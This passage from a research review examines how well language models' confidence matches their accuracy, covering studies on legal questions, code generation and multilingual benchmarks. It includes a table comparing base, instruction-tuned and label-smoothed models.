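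Floro and colleagues also filtered their dataset, keeping only pairs for which OpenAI's o3 had answered "yes", so every pair labelled "no" is one that o3 got wrong. Most of the ten language models they tested without fine-tuning answered "yes" far too often, and five answered "yes" at least 85% of the time.

Results for commercial assistants fit the hypothesis better. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) asked ChatGPT, Perplexity AI and Meta AI for legal conclusions and a confidence from 1 to 10. Accuracy fell on cases governed by modern statutes, but average confidence stayed between 8.8 and 9.4. The rate of high-confidence errors was 6.7% for ChatGPT, 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI. ChatGPT stated the highest confidence but had the fewest such errors, so its lower rate must come from higher accuracy. The study does not treat these rates as a formal measure of calibration.

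How a system combines evidence can also affect calibration. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in 1,000 real cases. Combining a language model's output with two formal methods for updating probabilities raised ECE from about 16 to 46 points. Saka, who works for a legal AI company, attributes the increase to a mismatch in the assumed starting probabilities. The cases were the same before and after, so their difficulty can't explain it.

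None of these studies measures one model's accuracy and ECE across legal tasks of increasing difficulty, so it is unclear whether low accuracy predicts high ECE in law.

### Programming

In programming, unlike in most other domains, a model writes a whole program instead of choosing an option, and researchers have to run the program to find out whether it works. *Functional Entropy* (2026), which evaluates confidence measures on 1,711 Python, Java and SQL problems, marks an SQL query as correct if its output matches that of a reference query. A faulty query can pass such a test by luck, which would make a model look slightly more accurate and less overconfident than it is.

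*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) compared how well models judge whether generated code is secure and whether it works. The models were overconfident, and their stated confidence had a higher ECE for whether the code worked than for whether it was secure. This held for every model and at all six settings for how randomly the models chose words. The study suggests that the two kinds of self-assessment differ in structure. But similar confidence in both judgments would be enough to produce this result if the code failed functional tests more often than security tests.

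Agreement among several generated programs gave a much lower ECE, about 7 points. These results don't show whether ECE rises as programming problems get harder.

### The same questions in different languages

Languages allow a cleaner comparison than subjects do, because people can translate the same questions into many languages. In *Zuse*, Imam (2026) used such questions to test three models that read a document and assign a probability to each of a fixed set of answers. The models have 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters and target 27 European languages. Of these languages, 26 had matching questions on reading comprehension and topic classification, with 400 questions per language.

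For the largest model, the difference between mean confidence and accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across languages. Chance alone would produce about 1.4 points, so language accounted for almost none of the variation. But across 11 data sources covering different tasks, the difference ranged from 7 points of underconfidence to 9 points of overconfidence.

Accuracy doesn't explain the variation between tasks. The largest model was 72.6% accurate at judging whether Nordic sentences are grammatical and 75.9% accurate on Norwegian quiz questions. Its ECE was also similar, at 8.2 and 9.1 points, but all three models were underconfident on grammar and overconfident on the quiz. The best temperature for each source would range from about 0.25 to 2.5, so no single temperature could correct them all.

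Pooling the sources hid much of this miscalibration because overconfidence on some tasks cancelled underconfidence on others. The overall ECE was 1.6 points, but the average of the separate ECEs, weighted by the number of questions, was 3.5. Accuracy can also be misleading. On Swiss court rulings, the largest model scored 78.7%, below the 79.3% it would have scored by always answering "no".

The results of a separate test of when to use a software tool fit the hypothesis better. The 27-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 57.5% and a mean confidence of 72.9%, while the 9-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 39.7% and a mean confidence of 67.8%. The smaller model's accuracy was 18 points lower but its confidence was only 5 points lower, so its overconfidence was nearly twice as large.

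The finding about languages has a narrow basis because the models target all 26 languages tested, which leaves little room for low accuracy to affect calibration. The largest model's reading accuracy was 85% on languages that its underlying Qwen model officially supports and 61% on others, so the unsupported languages would be a much stronger test of calibration. Imam trained most versions only once, used the European test data to choose between them, and founded the company that sells Zuse.

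Huang and colleagues also studied less widely used languages. They trained three base models to follow instructions, then tested them on MMLU-ProX (29 languages, up to ten options per question) and GlobalMMLU (42 languages, four options). The table shows percentages averaged over the languages for one of their training datasets.

| Model | Version | Accuracy, MMLU-ProX | ECE, MMLU-ProX | Accuracy, GlobalMMLU | ECE, GlobalMMLU |
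|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Base | 13.7 | 4.0 | 32.6 | 5.1 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 25.3 | 17.1 | 37.2 | 31.7 |
| | With label smoothing | 25.3 | 8.7 | 37.0 | 4.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Base | 23.8 | 15.0 | 35.4 | 4.1 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 27.5 | 13.2 | 37.2 | 5.3 |
| | With label smoothing | 27.3 | 11.3 | 37.4 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 19.2 | 14.3 | 43.1 | 2.3 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 25.9 | 15.9 | 43.9 | 7.1 |
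| | With label smoothing | 35.0 | 15.3 | 43.8 | 3.2 |

On the same questions, instruction-tuned models were more accurate than their base models in all six comparisons but had higher calibration error (ECE) in five. Huang and colleagues describe worse calibration after tuning as a consistent result, but Mistral on MMLU-ProX is an exception.

The clearest example is Yoruba, which does not appear in the tuning data. Tuning made the models more confident on Yoruba questions but no more accurate. It had apparently raised their confidence in general, even in a language in which they had learned nothing new. Label smoothing prevented much of the increase in confidence without changing accuracy.

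Comparing the two benchmarks gives conflicting evidence on whether difficulty worsens calibration. Every version of Mistral and Llama was less accurate on MMLU-ProX than on GlobalMMLU and had a higher ECE there. The base and ordinary tuned versions of Gemma had a lower ECE on MMLU-ProX, possibly because its larger number of answer options lowered Gemma's confidence. The tuned Gemma model's mean confidence was at most 42% on MMLU-ProX. On GlobalMMLU, it was about 69% if the model was overconfident throughout.

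Knowledge tied to a particular language may be a harder test than translated questions. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) reports that 12 models, when prompted to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, were significantly worse calibrated on such knowledge than on general facts. This comparison changes the subject matter as well as the language, so the result doesn't contradict Imam's.

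Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested Qwen2.5-7B and Jais, a model adapted for Arabic, on medical exams in both languages. Qwen answered 56.1% of the English questions and 43.0% of the Arabic ones correctly, while Jais answered 36.9% and 30.8% correctly. Both models were overconfident in both languages, with ECEs between 24 and 49 points. The two exams differ in subject, level and number of answer options, so Mariya does not attribute the differences in results to language.

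A single fitted temperature removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error in each case, leaving an error of at most about 9 points, while accuracy stayed as low as 31%. But the corrected confidence was of limited use when accuracy was low. Mariya used it to build lists of options that would contain the right answer 90% of the time. On average, these lists included 63% of the options for Qwen in English and 89% for Jais in Arabic, where they ruled out very few.
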